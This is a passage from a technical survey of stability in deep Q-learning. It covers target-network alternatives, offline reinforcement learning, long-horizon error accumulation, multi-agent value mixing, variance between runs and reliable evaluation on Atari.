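Besides layer normalization, PQN uses fresh data, which makes learning less off-policy, and λ-returns, which make it depend less on bootstrapping. Its success on Atari therefore does not show that layer normalization alone could replace DQN's target network, although removing the normalization clearly lowered its scores.

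The table compares it with Rainbow and with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. The scores are human-normalized, and the ten-game score estimates the median over all 57 games.

| Method | Frames per game | Training time per game | Ten-game score | Median of 57 games | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 200 million | 2.5 hours | 165% | – | – |
| PQN | 200 million | 1 hour | 191% | – | – |
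| PQN | 400 million | 2 hours | 243% | 245% | 40 |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 100 hours | 239% | 230% | 43 |

PQN matched Rainbow in a fiftieth of the time, but it needed twice as much game experience. Much of the speed comes from running many games at once and making fewer updates. PQN makes 780,000 updates for 200 million frames, compared with 12.5 million for Rainbow. In one test, adding a replay memory of a million transitions left PQN's final performance unchanged but made training take about six times as long.

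Under a harder protocol, in which the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action and the agent gets no signal when it loses a life, PQN needed 800 million frames and almost five hours to overtake Rainbow. It fell behind mainly on games that are hard to explore. Gallici and colleagues attribute this to its simple random exploration. The Atari results come from only three runs per game. PQN suits tasks with a fast simulator. It can learn with few parallel games, but it learns better and faster with many, and an agent controlling a single real robot cannot run copies in parallel.

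Layer normalization had worked less well in an earlier attempt to drop the target network. In *CrossNorm*, Bhatt, Argus and colleagues (2019) tried it on DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, using simulated robots. Training was stable without a target network, but scores were lower on average than with one. Their own solution was based on batch normalization.

### Why batch normalization is delicate

Batch normalization rescales each neuron's output using its average and standard deviation over a batch of examples, so one example's output depends on the others in the batch. A network also keeps running averages of these statistics, normally for use after training.

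In robot control, the value network takes both a state and an action as input. The current and next states come from the same replay memory and have similar statistics, but the stored actions come from older policies, while the next action in the target comes from the current one. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on the stored state-action pairs and 5 on the next pairs. Normalizing each batch separately subtracts 2 in the prediction and 5 in the target, so the same state and action would get a different value depending on the batch.

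Bhatt and colleagues instead computed the statistics from both batches together, which in this example subtracts 3.5 from both. With this change, DDPG without a target network improved on all four robots, whereas without normalization it learned none of the tasks. Subtracting the averages alone kept the values from diverging on a fixed set of stored data. In further tests, including Baird's counterexample, small errors in the averages could bring the divergence back. TD3 also improved, but only with smoother statistics that gave the stored data a weight of 99%.

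The method's 2024 successor, CrossQ, passes the current and next states and actions through a single network in one batch, as *Exploring the robustness of TractOracle methods in RL-based tractography* (2025) explains. It set a new record for data efficiency on a standard set of simulated robots. But *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) found the original brittle to tune on another set of control tasks. Normalizing the weights as well made it stable and allowed more updates per step.

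DQN's network does not take actions as input, so it does not have this mismatch, but batch normalization has done badly in this kind of network too. Gallici and colleagues found that it could lower PQN's scores on Atari, and in 2026 Vincent and colleagues reported lower scores with it in a five-game comparison.

Palenicek and colleagues traced the problem to the running averages. The network and the screens it receives keep changing during training, so averages collected earlier no longer fit. They tested this on 26 Atari games with C51, which has a target network. When the target network used running averages, batch normalization cut C51's performance over training to 48% of the level without normalization. When the target network used the current batch's statistics instead, performance rose to 154% of that level. Making the running averages adapt faster gave results in between.

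PQN has no target network, but it showed the same sensitivity. On Pong, with the stored averages that Gallici and colleagues had used, the agent played no better than random. When it used current-batch statistics both to choose actions and to compute targets, it averaged 20.45 points out of a possible 21. PQN can easily use current-batch statistics because it always has 128 current screens to average over, far more than an agent playing a single game would have.

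### Predicting a value as a classification problem

In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) replaced DQN's squared error with a classification loss, the type used to train image classifiers. Their method divides the range of possible values into bins, and the network predicts a probability for each. The Q-value is the average of the bins' centers, weighted by these probabilities.

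Each target must also become a set of probabilities. Their best method, HL-Gauss, centers a normal distribution on the target and gives each bin the share of the distribution that falls inside it. With bins one point wide, a standard deviation of 0.75 and a target of 6, the bin at 6 gets about 50%, those at 5 and 7 get 23% each, and those at 4 and 8 get 2% each. Rainbow and C51 also predict probabilities, but theirs represent how widely the actual returns vary, while HL-Gauss spreads a single target across nearby bins.

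HL-Gauss beat squared error and C51 on 60 Atari games, with 200 million frames of training per game. Farebrother and colleagues also trained single networks of up to 80 million weights on recorded play from 40 games. Performance with squared error leveled off as the networks grew, while HL-Gauss kept improving and finished about 45% above the best earlier result. On simulated robot-arm tasks, HL-Gauss raised peak performance by 67%.

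Predicting probabilities over a fixed range also keeps the Q-values bounded, but this does not explain the gains. A network that predicted probabilities but trained on squared error did no better than ordinary DQN. The advantage seems to come partly from handling random variation in the targets. The Atari tests normally repeated the previous action at random a quarter of the time, and when Farebrother and colleagues turned this off, HL-Gauss did about as well as squared error. HL-Gauss made training more robust, but their agents still used a target network.

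### Controlling what enters the target

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* attributes instability to three mechanisms that reinforce one another. One is a feedback loop triggered by rewards. Suppose moving left earns a point. The update raises the value of moving left on that screen and, because the next screen looks similar, on that one too. The target is then more likely to use the value of moving left, which raises both values further. If this continued with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the value would approach 100, even if the agent could earn the point only once.

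As evidence, its developers counted how often the target chose the action the agent had just taken in the game Alien, and found a strong preference for repeating it. This does not prove that the target was wrong, because successive screens are similar and the best action is often the same.

Another mechanism is noise in the ranking of actions. When two actions have nearly equal values, small errors can decide which one the agent takes, even if the errors average out to zero, and a poor choice leads to less useful data. The remaining mechanism is the growth of a few oversized weights at high replay ratios, which occurs alongside a loss of plasticity.

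The proposed agent has a remedy for each:

- **Targets.** One network chooses the next action and another values it. After a positive reward, the target may not choose the same action again. An upper limit based on the returns of greedy play stops the targets from growing too large.
- **Noise.** The agent averages 16 networks, each of which predicts 51 quantiles of the return. If the networks' errors were independent, averaging would cut their standard deviation to a quarter.
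- **Oversized weights.** The agent resets a layer if its largest weight is more than six times the size that 99% of its weights stay below.

Each of the 16 networks has a target network. On Atari 100k, the agent's interquartile mean was 107% of the human level, compared with 104.5% for BBF, a strong agent that combines high replay ratios with resets. The agent's median was also higher than BBF's, at 104.5% against 91.7%, but its mean was lower, at 180% against 225%. On Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, it beat PPO on levels it had not trained on.

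Tests of the separate parts were less convincing. On four Atari games, banning the repeated action and resetting layers each clearly helped only on Alien. On the other three, the agent sometimes did slightly better without the ban, which fits the objection that repeating an action is often correct. Larger groups of networks helped on most of the games, so averaging may explain more of the agent's success than the two new rules.

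### Tests by other groups

PQN has the best outside support. Palenicek and colleagues ran the original code for 400 million frames on 26 Atari games, with ten runs per game instead of three. They also tried batch normalization with current-batch statistics and the HL-Gauss loss. The table gives the final interquartile means:

| Normalization in PQN | Squared error | HL-Gauss |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 414% | about 467% |
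| Batch normalization, current-batch statistics | 459% | about 467% |

All four versions played far above human level without a target network. HL-Gauss raised the final score by about 13% with layer normalization but only 2% with batch normalization, so its benefit depends on the rest of the agent. These runs used the original code, so they confirm that the results repeat, but not that an independent implementation would achieve them. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), from another group, also describes PQN as stable without a target network or replay memory.

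According to Palenicek and colleagues, several later methods for robot control keep batch normalization, CrossQ's central idea, but bring back the target network that CrossQ removed. Only the groups that developed target-aligned learning and controlled bootstrapping have reported results for them, and neither group tested its full method on all 57 Atari games.

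## What goes wrong with fixed data and long tasks?

PQN needs no replay memory because it plays constantly and always has fresh data. In offline reinforcement learning, by contrast, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and never tries its own choices. This suits tasks where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, such as controlling a real robot or treating patients. Q-learning can use recorded data because it is off-policy, and DQN already trains on stored transitions. But DQN also keeps playing, so when it overrates an action, it usually takes that action and sees the actual result. An offline agent can't correct its overestimates this way.

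### The value of an untried action

Suppose a task has one state and three actions, each of which leads back to the same state, and γ is 0.9. Walking earns 1 point, waiting earns 0.5 and jumping loses 1. The best policy is to walk forever, which is worth 10. The data contain 500 examples each of walking and waiting, but none of jumping.

| Action | Examples | Reward | True value | Estimate before training | Estimate after training |
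|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 500 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 11.8 |
| Wait | 500 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Jump | 0 | −1 | 8 | 12 | 12 |

The estimate of 12 for jumping is a guess, which a network might produce by generalizing from other actions. It is the highest estimate, so it enters every target, and the target for walking becomes 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8. The data contain no examples of jumping that would lower the estimate. The trained agent therefore jumps at every step and gets a discounted return of −10, while predicting 12. An agent that could act during training would jump, lose a point and get a target of −1 + 0.9 × 12 = 9.8. It would then prefer walking, and its values would gradually fall to the correct ones.

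In a network, the error can also grow through the feedback loop that Achiam and colleagues described, because updates for walking and waiting also change the value of jumping. If the value of jumping always stays 2 above the value of walking, jumping settles at 30 and walking at 28. If it always stays 20% above, both values grow without limit.

### Learning from another agent's data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. The network assigns unrealistic values to states and actions that the data do not cover. These values can be too high or too low, but taking the maximum tends to select the ones that are too high.

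They demonstrated it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, the predecessor of TD3. One agent controlled the robot and collected data. Another agent of the same design learned only from those data, in three settings:

- **Final buffer:** the data were all one million transitions from the first agent's training, during which it added a lot of noise to its actions.
- **Concurrent:** both agents trained at the same time from the same replay memory, but only the first one acted.
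- **Imitation:** the data were one million transitions from an agent that had already finished training.

The agent that did not act performed much worse than the one that did in all three settings. The concurrent result is the most surprising, because both agents used the same algorithm and data, yet the gap appeared in every run. The data came from the acting agent's own choices, so training on it could correct that agent's mistakes but not the other's.

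To check the offline agent's value estimates, Fujimoto and his colleagues let it play on from recorded states and added up its discounted rewards. The estimates were unstable or diverged in all three settings, while those of the acting agent in the concurrent setting stayed stable. With the expert's data, the offline agent's estimates grew rapidly, and it soon stopped choosing the expert's actions and failed to learn.

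Fixed data do not always cause problems. On two small tasks, including swinging up a pendulum, DDPG learned well from only 5,000 random steps, because random actions covered most of what could happen.

### Staying close to the recorded actions

One remedy is to keep the agent from choosing actions unlike those in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, BCQ, trains a second network to propose actions that resemble the recorded ones, adjusts them slightly and takes the one with the highest Q-value. It amounts to imitation with a single proposal and no adjustment, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as proposals and adjustments become unlimited.

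In all the experiments, BCQ matched or beat the agent that had collected the data. When it learned from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time, it did much better than that expert. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, if values are stored in a table and the task has no randomness, the learned policy is at least as good as the one that produced the data, from any recorded state.

Matching the policy that produced the data is easier than improving on it. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when all the data came from a single policy, neither standard agents nor the methods then available for learning from fixed data outperformed that policy.

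Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a later method, never evaluates actions missing from the recorded data. It estimates a state's value with a squared error that penalizes estimates below the recorded actions' values more than estimates above them. For example, if two equally common actions are worth 10 and 9.5, and underestimates are penalized nine times as heavily as overestimates, the state's estimated value is 9.95. The estimate is close to the maximum but cannot exceed the best recorded action's estimated value.

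### Conservative Q-learning

Instead of restricting the actions, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lower the values of actions that the data do not support. Their method, CQL, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

L = α · [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ] + ½ · ( y − Q(s, a) )²

In this formula, *a* is the recorded action, the sum is over all possible actions *a′*, and *y* is the usual target. The weight α now sets the strength of the penalty and is not a step size. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum. For the estimates 11.8, 11.3 and 12 in the table above, it equals 12.84.

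Minimizing the penalty lowers all the values, especially the highest, and raises those of the recorded actions. With α = 1, it pushes the value of jumping down with a strength of 0.43 and the values of walking and waiting up with strengths of 0.15 and 0.29. If walking had the highest estimate, as it should, the penalty would hardly affect jumping.

Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, CQL's estimate of its policy's value in each recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than the true value. Its estimate for a single action can still be too high. The necessary α shrinks with more data.

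The basic proof assumes a table of Q-values and data that include every action in each recorded state, so it doesn't cover the jumping example. Kumar and his co-workers extended the result to linear functions and to an idealized type of neural network, but left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

They also measured the gap between predicted and actual returns on three sets of Hopper data. The table compares CQL with taking the smallest of several value estimates, and with BEAR, which stays close to the recorded actions:

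| Data | Smallest of 2 estimates | Smallest of 20 estimates | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-quality policy | +26 trillion | +885,000 | +4 | −7 |
| Mixed policies | +15 million | +2,470 | +1,399 | −11 |
| Medium and expert policies | +3.7 million | +24,050 | +66 | −43 |

Clipped double Q-learning, which uses the smaller of two estimates, often underestimates values when the agent can collect new data. On these fixed datasets it overestimated them by millions or trillions, probably because all the networks were extrapolating to the same actions missing from the data. CQL was the only method whose predictions were too low on all three datasets.

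CQL also worked on Atari games. When it trained on 1% of the transitions from a DQN agent's training, it scored 14,012 on Q\*bert and 61 on Breakout, while the better of two other agents on each game scored 384 and 11. With 10% of the transitions, it still led on those games but fell behind on Seaquest and Asterix.

But a pessimistic agent may reject a good action simply because it is rare in the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert data with random data for two simulated robots and found that CQL did worse as the share of random data rose. CQL's penalty favors recorded actions whether they are good or bad. However, any method might do worse as expert examples become rarer, so the decline may not be due to pessimism alone.

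### How errors add up over a long task

Errors can accumulate over a long task even when the data cover every action, because each bootstrapped target includes the next estimate's error and may add its own. Discounting limits the total, as it does for maximization bias. Without discounting, if every update adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the error is 10 at 100 steps from the end of the task and about 410 at 4,096 steps. With 64 real rewards in each target, 4,096 steps need only 64 bootstraps, so the error is 6.4 if each bootstrap still adds 0.1.

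Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this with a simulated combination lock. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent loses a point at every step until it reaches the end. They trained DQN on locks of 256 to 4,096 states, using fixed data that covered all the states and actions.

As the locks got longer, performance fell faster for one-step DQN than for DQN with 64-step returns. Both had similar gaps between their predictions and training targets, so the training loss did not reflect that the one-step version's Q-values were much further from the true values. These errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target network updates helped little or not at all.

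### What a billion transitions did not fix

Park and colleagues then tested whether enough data could overcome the problem on four harder simulated robotics tasks: moving eight cubes, solving two sizes of a button puzzle with a robot arm, and guiding a humanoid through a giant maze. In each task, the agent received a reward only for reaching a given goal.

Their datasets ranged from one million to one billion transitions, up to 1,000 times the usual size. To isolate decision-making, they gave the agents exact positions instead of images and made sure the data covered what the tasks required. They tested an imitation method and three offline reinforcement learning methods, including IQL.

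None of the four methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion transitions, and all failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Success rates often leveled off far below 100%. The data probably didn't cause these failures, because the same methods succeeded on versions of the tasks with fewer objects, using data from the same scripted program.

Park and his co-workers also tried these changes, mostly on the best-performing offline method:

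- networks with up to 591 million weights, 35 times as many as the largest standard ones, which took eight days to train
- Transformers, the type of network behind large language models
- ten value networks instead of two
- different learning rates, target network speeds and batch sizes
- five times as much training

Some of these helped on certain tasks, particularly the maze, but none fixed the problem on all four. An early trial of the HL-Gauss loss, which had helped Atari agents, also didn't significantly improve results.

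Shorter horizons helped more. Adding multi-step returns to one method, without changing its network or loss, greatly improved results on many of the tasks. But on the eight-cube task, the agent also needed a hierarchical policy, in which one network proposes an intermediate goal and another chooses the actions to reach it. A hierarchical policy improved even imitation learning, which learns no values, so errors from bootstrapping do not explain all the failures.

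Park and colleagues combined both ideas in SHARSA. It generates several intermediate goals that resemble those in the data, picks the best using a value network with multi-step returns, and imitates the recorded actions to reach it. SHARSA and a variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, but neither mastered them all. The approach also assumes that short stretches of recorded behavior are nearly optimal.

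### Shorter chains of estimates

Multi-step returns usually have their own bias, because the stored rewards come from another policy's actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) avoids this by using a value network that evaluates a whole sequence of actions instead of only the first one. The agent then carries out the sequence as planned, so it reacts more slowly to unexpected events. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) shows when evaluating whole sequences is better than using ordinary multi-step returns, and its own method beat the previous best on the hardest tasks of OGBench, the benchmark that Park and colleagues drew on.

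Using *n*-step returns also shortens the chain of bootstraps only by a factor of *n*. With 64-step returns, a task of a million steps still needs 15,625 bootstraps. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, proposed joining two stretches of similar length at each stage, which needs about 20 stages in the best case.

Their method applies to tasks with no randomness where the agent must reach a goal. A state *d* steps from the goal has value γᵈ, so the value of a route is the product of the values of its two halves. With γ = 0.99, each half of a 100-step route has a value of 0.605, and the whole route has a value of 0.605 × 0.605 = 0.366.

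Finding the shortest route means taking a maximum over all possible halfway points, which brings overestimation back. *Transitive RL* therefore considers only points on the recorded route and replaces the strict maximum with a softer one, like the one in IQL.

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, went further by training on short stretches before the longer ones that contain them. Their method always splits a stretch at its midpoint, so this part of the training needs no maximum. It learns only how long the recorded route took, so a second loss, which uses multi-step returns, joins parts of different recordings into shorter routes. On the five hardest long tasks in OGBench, their method scored 64 on average, compared with 55 for the best earlier method.

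Other 2026 papers address what these shortcuts leave out. *GTRL* (2026) adds a one-step update to keep the values accurate when an action can have several outcomes. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) keeps one-step targets but adds a penalty when a value conflicts with a longer stretch of experience. According to *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026), a fixed number of steps can steady the values but hide important short-range decisions, so its method varies the number.

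Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that some tasks cannot be solved from short stretches of experience alone, no matter how much data there is. In one example, a greedy action earns a point at each of 11 steps, but taking it even once leads to a penalty of, say, 100 points at the end. An agent that counts only the first 11 rewards will choose the greedy action every time and finish with −89 instead of 0. A multi-step return that ends with a value estimate can still carry the penalty back to earlier steps if the state records that the agent has taken the greedy action.

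### When several agents share a value

In multi-agent learning, each agent in a team has its own Q-values, and a method must combine them into one value for the team. Adding them up is the simplest way, but it cannot represent some forms of cooperation. In a small game where the team chooses between a safe 7 points and a risky 8, adding the values led to the safe choice. With a mixing network, which learns how to combine the values, the team chose the 8.

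However, the mixing network can be unstable. Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026), in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a two-agent simulated ant on expert data. Training stayed stable with separate value networks and when values were added together, but the Q-values grew exponentially with a mixing network.

In a simplified analysis, errors can grow from one target to the next when γ times the mixing network's gain is greater than 1. The gain is the most by which the network can magnify a change in the agents' values. With γ = 0.99 and a gain of 1.5, an error could be almost 1.5 times as large in the next target. The larger values also cause larger policy updates, which feed back into the targets.

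One remedy rescales predictions and targets using the average and spread of the current batch of Q-values. If the average is 102 and the spread is 2, a prediction of 104 becomes 1 and a target of 110 becomes 4. Because both are rescaled in the same way, the correct solution doesn't change. In the ant experiment, this stopped the growth, and the agents performed about as well as the expert data.

Rescaling the loss does not guarantee stability, because it changes only the size of the updates to the value network. In the two-state example, smaller updates only delayed the divergence.

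Lee and colleagues then compared ways of building such agents in 16,384 runs on continuous-control tasks. The stabilized mixing network came first or second in 17 of 24 combinations of methods and datasets. How the agents learned their values mattered less than how the values were combined and turned into policies. Policies that imitated the better actions in the data were more reliable than policies that maximized the Q-value with a penalty for straying from the data. A small departure by one agent can produce a combination of actions that the data do not contain.

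### Value learning for language-model agents

For an agent built on a large language model, an action can be a whole message, so the network cannot have one output per action as DQN does. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) adds two small networks to the language model. One estimates the value of the situation and the other the value of a message. They learn from fixed data with implicit Q-learning (IQL), and the agent then learns to imitate the recorded messages with the highest estimated values.

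Other methods avoid bootstrapping by estimating values from complete returns. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses both a language version of IQL and a simpler method that predicts the complete recorded return. *ProAct* (2026) uses complete returns because language-model agents collect experience much more slowly than the small networks of traditional deep reinforcement learning. With too little data, value networks give noisy estimates and training often becomes unstable. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) keeps bootstrapping but trains a model to evaluate actions in words rather than with a single number.

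## Why do identical training runs produce different agents?

Two agents trained with the same program and settings usually play differently. Training uses random numbers to set the network's starting weights, choose exploratory moves and draw transitions from the replay memory. The computer generates these numbers from a starting number called the random seed, so runs with different seeds differ from the beginning. The differences then grow because a Q-learning agent produces its own training data. A small difference in the estimated values can make another action look best. That action leads to different screens, and training on them changes the values again.

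### How a small difference grows

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a version of DQN in which they controlled every source of randomness. Five runs on Breakout then produced identical scores. Next they let one source vary at a time, with five runs for each and 20 million time steps per run:

| What varied between the runs | Average final score | Standard deviation, relative to the average |
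|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 147 | 0% |
| Batches drawn from the replay memory | 133 | 7% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 127 | 12% |
| Exploratory moves | 127 | 17% |
| Random repeats of the previous action in the game | 29 | 38% |
| Starting weights | 109 | 44% |

Rounding is the most surprising source of variation between identical runs. Nagarajan and his co-workers trained five agents that began with the same weights and made the same exploratory moves. Tiny rounding differences took tens of thousands of steps to change an action, but after that the agents' experiences diverged, and so did their scores. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, however, and the team could not establish that starting weights matter more than exploratory moves.

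Fixing the seed does not reliably remove the variation. Nagarajan's program gave different results on two computers with different graphics processors and software. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports running an agent 100 times on each game, then repeating all the runs with the same seeds. The two sets of scores had little correlation. Results from one seed also don't show how well a method works with other seeds. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends measuring the variation and keeping enough records to rerun each seed, without requiring every run to match exactly.

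### How often the best action changes

Small errors matter most when actions have nearly equal values. In Breakout, the agent can make almost any move while the ball is far away and still reach it in time. The choice matters only later, when it affects the direction in which the ball bounces. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* compared the Q-values of a strong and a weak network, both from late in training, on such a screen. The values were very similar, but the networks chose different actions.

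An update can make the network's value estimates more accurate but its policy worse. Suppose two actions are worth 2 and 3, and the network estimates them at 0 and 1. It correctly picks the second action. If an update changes the estimates to 2 and 1, the first error disappears and the second stays the same, but the network now picks the worse action.

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a single update changes the greedy action, by comparing the network before and after the update. On Atari, the greedy action changed in about 9% of states for Double DQN, and in about 6% for R2D2, an agent with a different type of network and much larger batches. Over the ten million or so updates of a full training run, the greedy action in an average state would change about a million times. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners,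 including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000.

Most of these changes do not improve the agent. In Pong, about 5% of greedy actions still changed with every update after the score had stopped rising. To find the cause, Schaul and colleagues continued training a strong Double DQN agent, changing one condition at a time. Greedy actions still changed often when the data came from a fixed policy, and when complete returns replaced the bootstrapped targets. They changed much less often only when the team trained just the last, linear layer of the network. A method that widens the gap between the best action and the others also reduced the changes. The changes probably happen because each update, computed from only 32 transitions, shifts the values of many other states, and many actions are close enough in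 value for a small shift to reverse their order.

Changes in the agent's policy during training also help it explore. Double DQN still learned well on many games when it made no random moves after the first 2% of training, but its performance often collapsed if it also chose actions with the rarely updated target network. Choosing actions with a separate copy of the network, refreshed about every 1,000 updates, kept most of the benefit of these changes, so the agent needs far less policy change than training produces.

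*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) analyzed a feedback loop of unintended changes in values and policies. An update changes the values of states outside its batch, which alters the policy, and the altered policy affects the next value updates.

### Measuring reliability

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) drew wide attention to the problem by testing policy-gradient and actor–critic methods, not DQN. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO, a policy-gradient method, ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that a statistical test gave a 0.16% probability of a gap that large arising by chance. Anyone who took the two groups for different methods would have concluded that one was better. According to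 *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper they reviewed, including their own, had used five seeds or fewer.

Results also varied between implementations of the same method. With the same network and settings, three published implementations of TRPO averaged returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah.

An average score does not show this kind of variation, so Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed separate measures for it:

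| Where scores vary | Typical variation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Within one training run | Spread of the changes between evaluations | Average of the largest sudden drops, and of the largest falls from an earlier peak |
| Between training runs | Spread of the runs' scores | Average of the worst runs |
| Between games played by one trained agent | Spread of the game scores | Average of the worst games |

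The spread is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If an agent's successive evaluations are 100, 300, 250, 400 and 150, its final fall from the peak of 400 is 250. To measure the worst runs, a researcher might train 20 agents and average the lowest-scoring two. If those two score 50 and 150, the result is 100, however well the other 18 play.

Chan and colleagues applied the reliability measures to four relatives of DQN on 60 Atari games. Rainbow had a better median score than IQN, an agent that learns the distribution of returns, but IQN was more reliable on many of the measures. On simulated robots, Soft Actor-Critic and TD3 had similar median performance, but Soft Actor-Critic was more reliable during training on every measure. The Atari data contained only five runs per game, so the worst-case figures across runs depend on very few agents. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement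 Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) adapts Chan and colleagues' approach to compare reward functions for agents that defend computer networks.

### How published scores hide instability

*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* describes DQN agents that average over 400 points on Breakout and then only about 200 after more training. Scores taken from the best saved network, like those of Mnih and colleagues, don't show these drops, or collapses like those on Asterix and Wizard of Wor.

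Picking the best result also inflates the score, for the same reason that taking the maximum inflates Q-values. Machado and colleagues point out that a second, independent evaluation of the saved network removes this bias. This second evaluation still doesn't show how stable training was.

Reporting an agent's highest score from several evaluations can reverse a comparison. The published result for an agent called CURL was its highest score from ten evaluations during training, and it appeared to beat DER, a version of Rainbow for small amounts of data. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result.

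Results also depend on which average is used. Two agents in one comparison scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond, which alone adds more than 90 percentage points to a mean over 55 games. The median avoids this problem, but it can stay the same even if an agent scores zero on nearly half the games. It also varies a lot between sets of runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five agents 100 times on each of the 26 games of Atari 100k and found that detecting a 25% improvement in the median took about 25 runs per game, and a 10% improvement about 100. Most studies use three to ten runs, partly because five full-length runs on more than 50 games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

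### The interquartile mean and its uncertainty

Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of the scores. Suppose an agent plays four games, with two training runs for each, and gets these human-normalized scores:

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 80% |
| C | 90% | 110% |
| D | 100% | 1,500% |

The mean is 244%, largely because of one run on game D. The median of the four game averages is 75%. The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the two lowest and two highest of the eight scores (0, 20, 50, 80, 90, 100, 110 and 1,500) and averages the remaining four, which gives 80%. If the best run had scored 3,000%, the mean would be 431%, but the IQM would still be 80%.

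A single number does not show how much the result would change with new runs. To estimate this, Agarwal and colleagues use the statistical bootstrap, which has nothing to do with bootstrapping in Q-learning:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as there were originally, allowing the same run to come up more than once.
2. Calculate the IQM of the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

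One draw might pick run 2 twice for game A, run 1 twice for games B and D, and both runs for game C, which gives an IQM of 72.5%. Over all possible draws, the 95% range is about 58% to 93%, so a rival agent with an IQM of 90% would not be clearly better. This range is too narrow because there are only two runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals were still too narrow with three runs but good with ten. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends bootstrap intervals for most comparisons.

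Applying these tools to published Atari results cast doubt on several reported advances. Researchers had considered C51 much better than DQN, but its confidence interval overlapped heavily with that of a DQN trained with a newer optimizer. The IQM discards the worst quarter of the runs, so an agent that fails completely in a fifth of its runs can have the same IQM as one that merely plays badly in them. The worst-case measures of Chan and colleagues distinguish these two agents.

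### A harder Atari test

Atari games contain no randomness of their own, so an agent can score well by memorizing a sequence of moves. Machado and colleagues showed this with a program called the Brute, which ignores the screen and repeats the best sequence it has found, with occasional random changes. After 50 million frames on Space Invaders, it scored 1,432 points, more than twice DQN's 673.

They then introduced sticky actions, which give the game a 25% chance on every frame of repeating the previous action instead of the one the agent has just chosen. The delay is usually short, and the chance that a new action has still not taken effect after five frames is only 0.1%. Sticky actions still reduced the Brute to 148 points, the level of random play, while DQN scored 687.

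The revised test also changes other rules:

- The agent can always use all 18 joystick actions, including those that do nothing in a particular game.
- It gets no signal when it loses a life.
- Researchers choose its settings on a few games and test it on the others.
- Its score is the average of its last 100 training games, measured after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames.

An agent that learns a good policy and then loses it gets a low final score under these rules. Machado and colleagues trained DQN five times on each of 60 games. The table compares some of the results with the 2015 scores, which came from a single run per game and the best saved network:

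| Game | 10 million frames | 50 million | 100 million | 200 million | 2015 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 14 | 75 | 58 | 35 | 401 |
| Seaquest | 312 | 1,431 | 1,573 | 1,486 | 5,286 |
| Space Invaders | 212 | 687 | 787 | 824 | 1,976 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,676 | 2,626 | 2,965 | 3,116 | 2,311 |
| Enduro | 473 | 578 | 597 | 688 | 302 |

Many rules changed at once, so the last two columns do not isolate any one cause. On Breakout, sticky actions probably explain much of the gap, since Nagarajan and colleagues also saw far lower scores with them. But they can't explain the decline from 75 points to 35, because the rules didn't change during that period. The five runs' scores had also spread out by then, with a standard deviation of 23 points.

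DQN had its highest score at 200 million frames on only 35 of the 60 games, compared with 50 for a simpler method that used linear functions and hand-designed features. None of DQN's declines between 100 and 200 million frames was statistically significant, but Machado and colleagues cautioned that five runs may be too few to detect one. Researchers still follow these rules, for example in *Deep Double Q-learning*.

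### Settings and missing details

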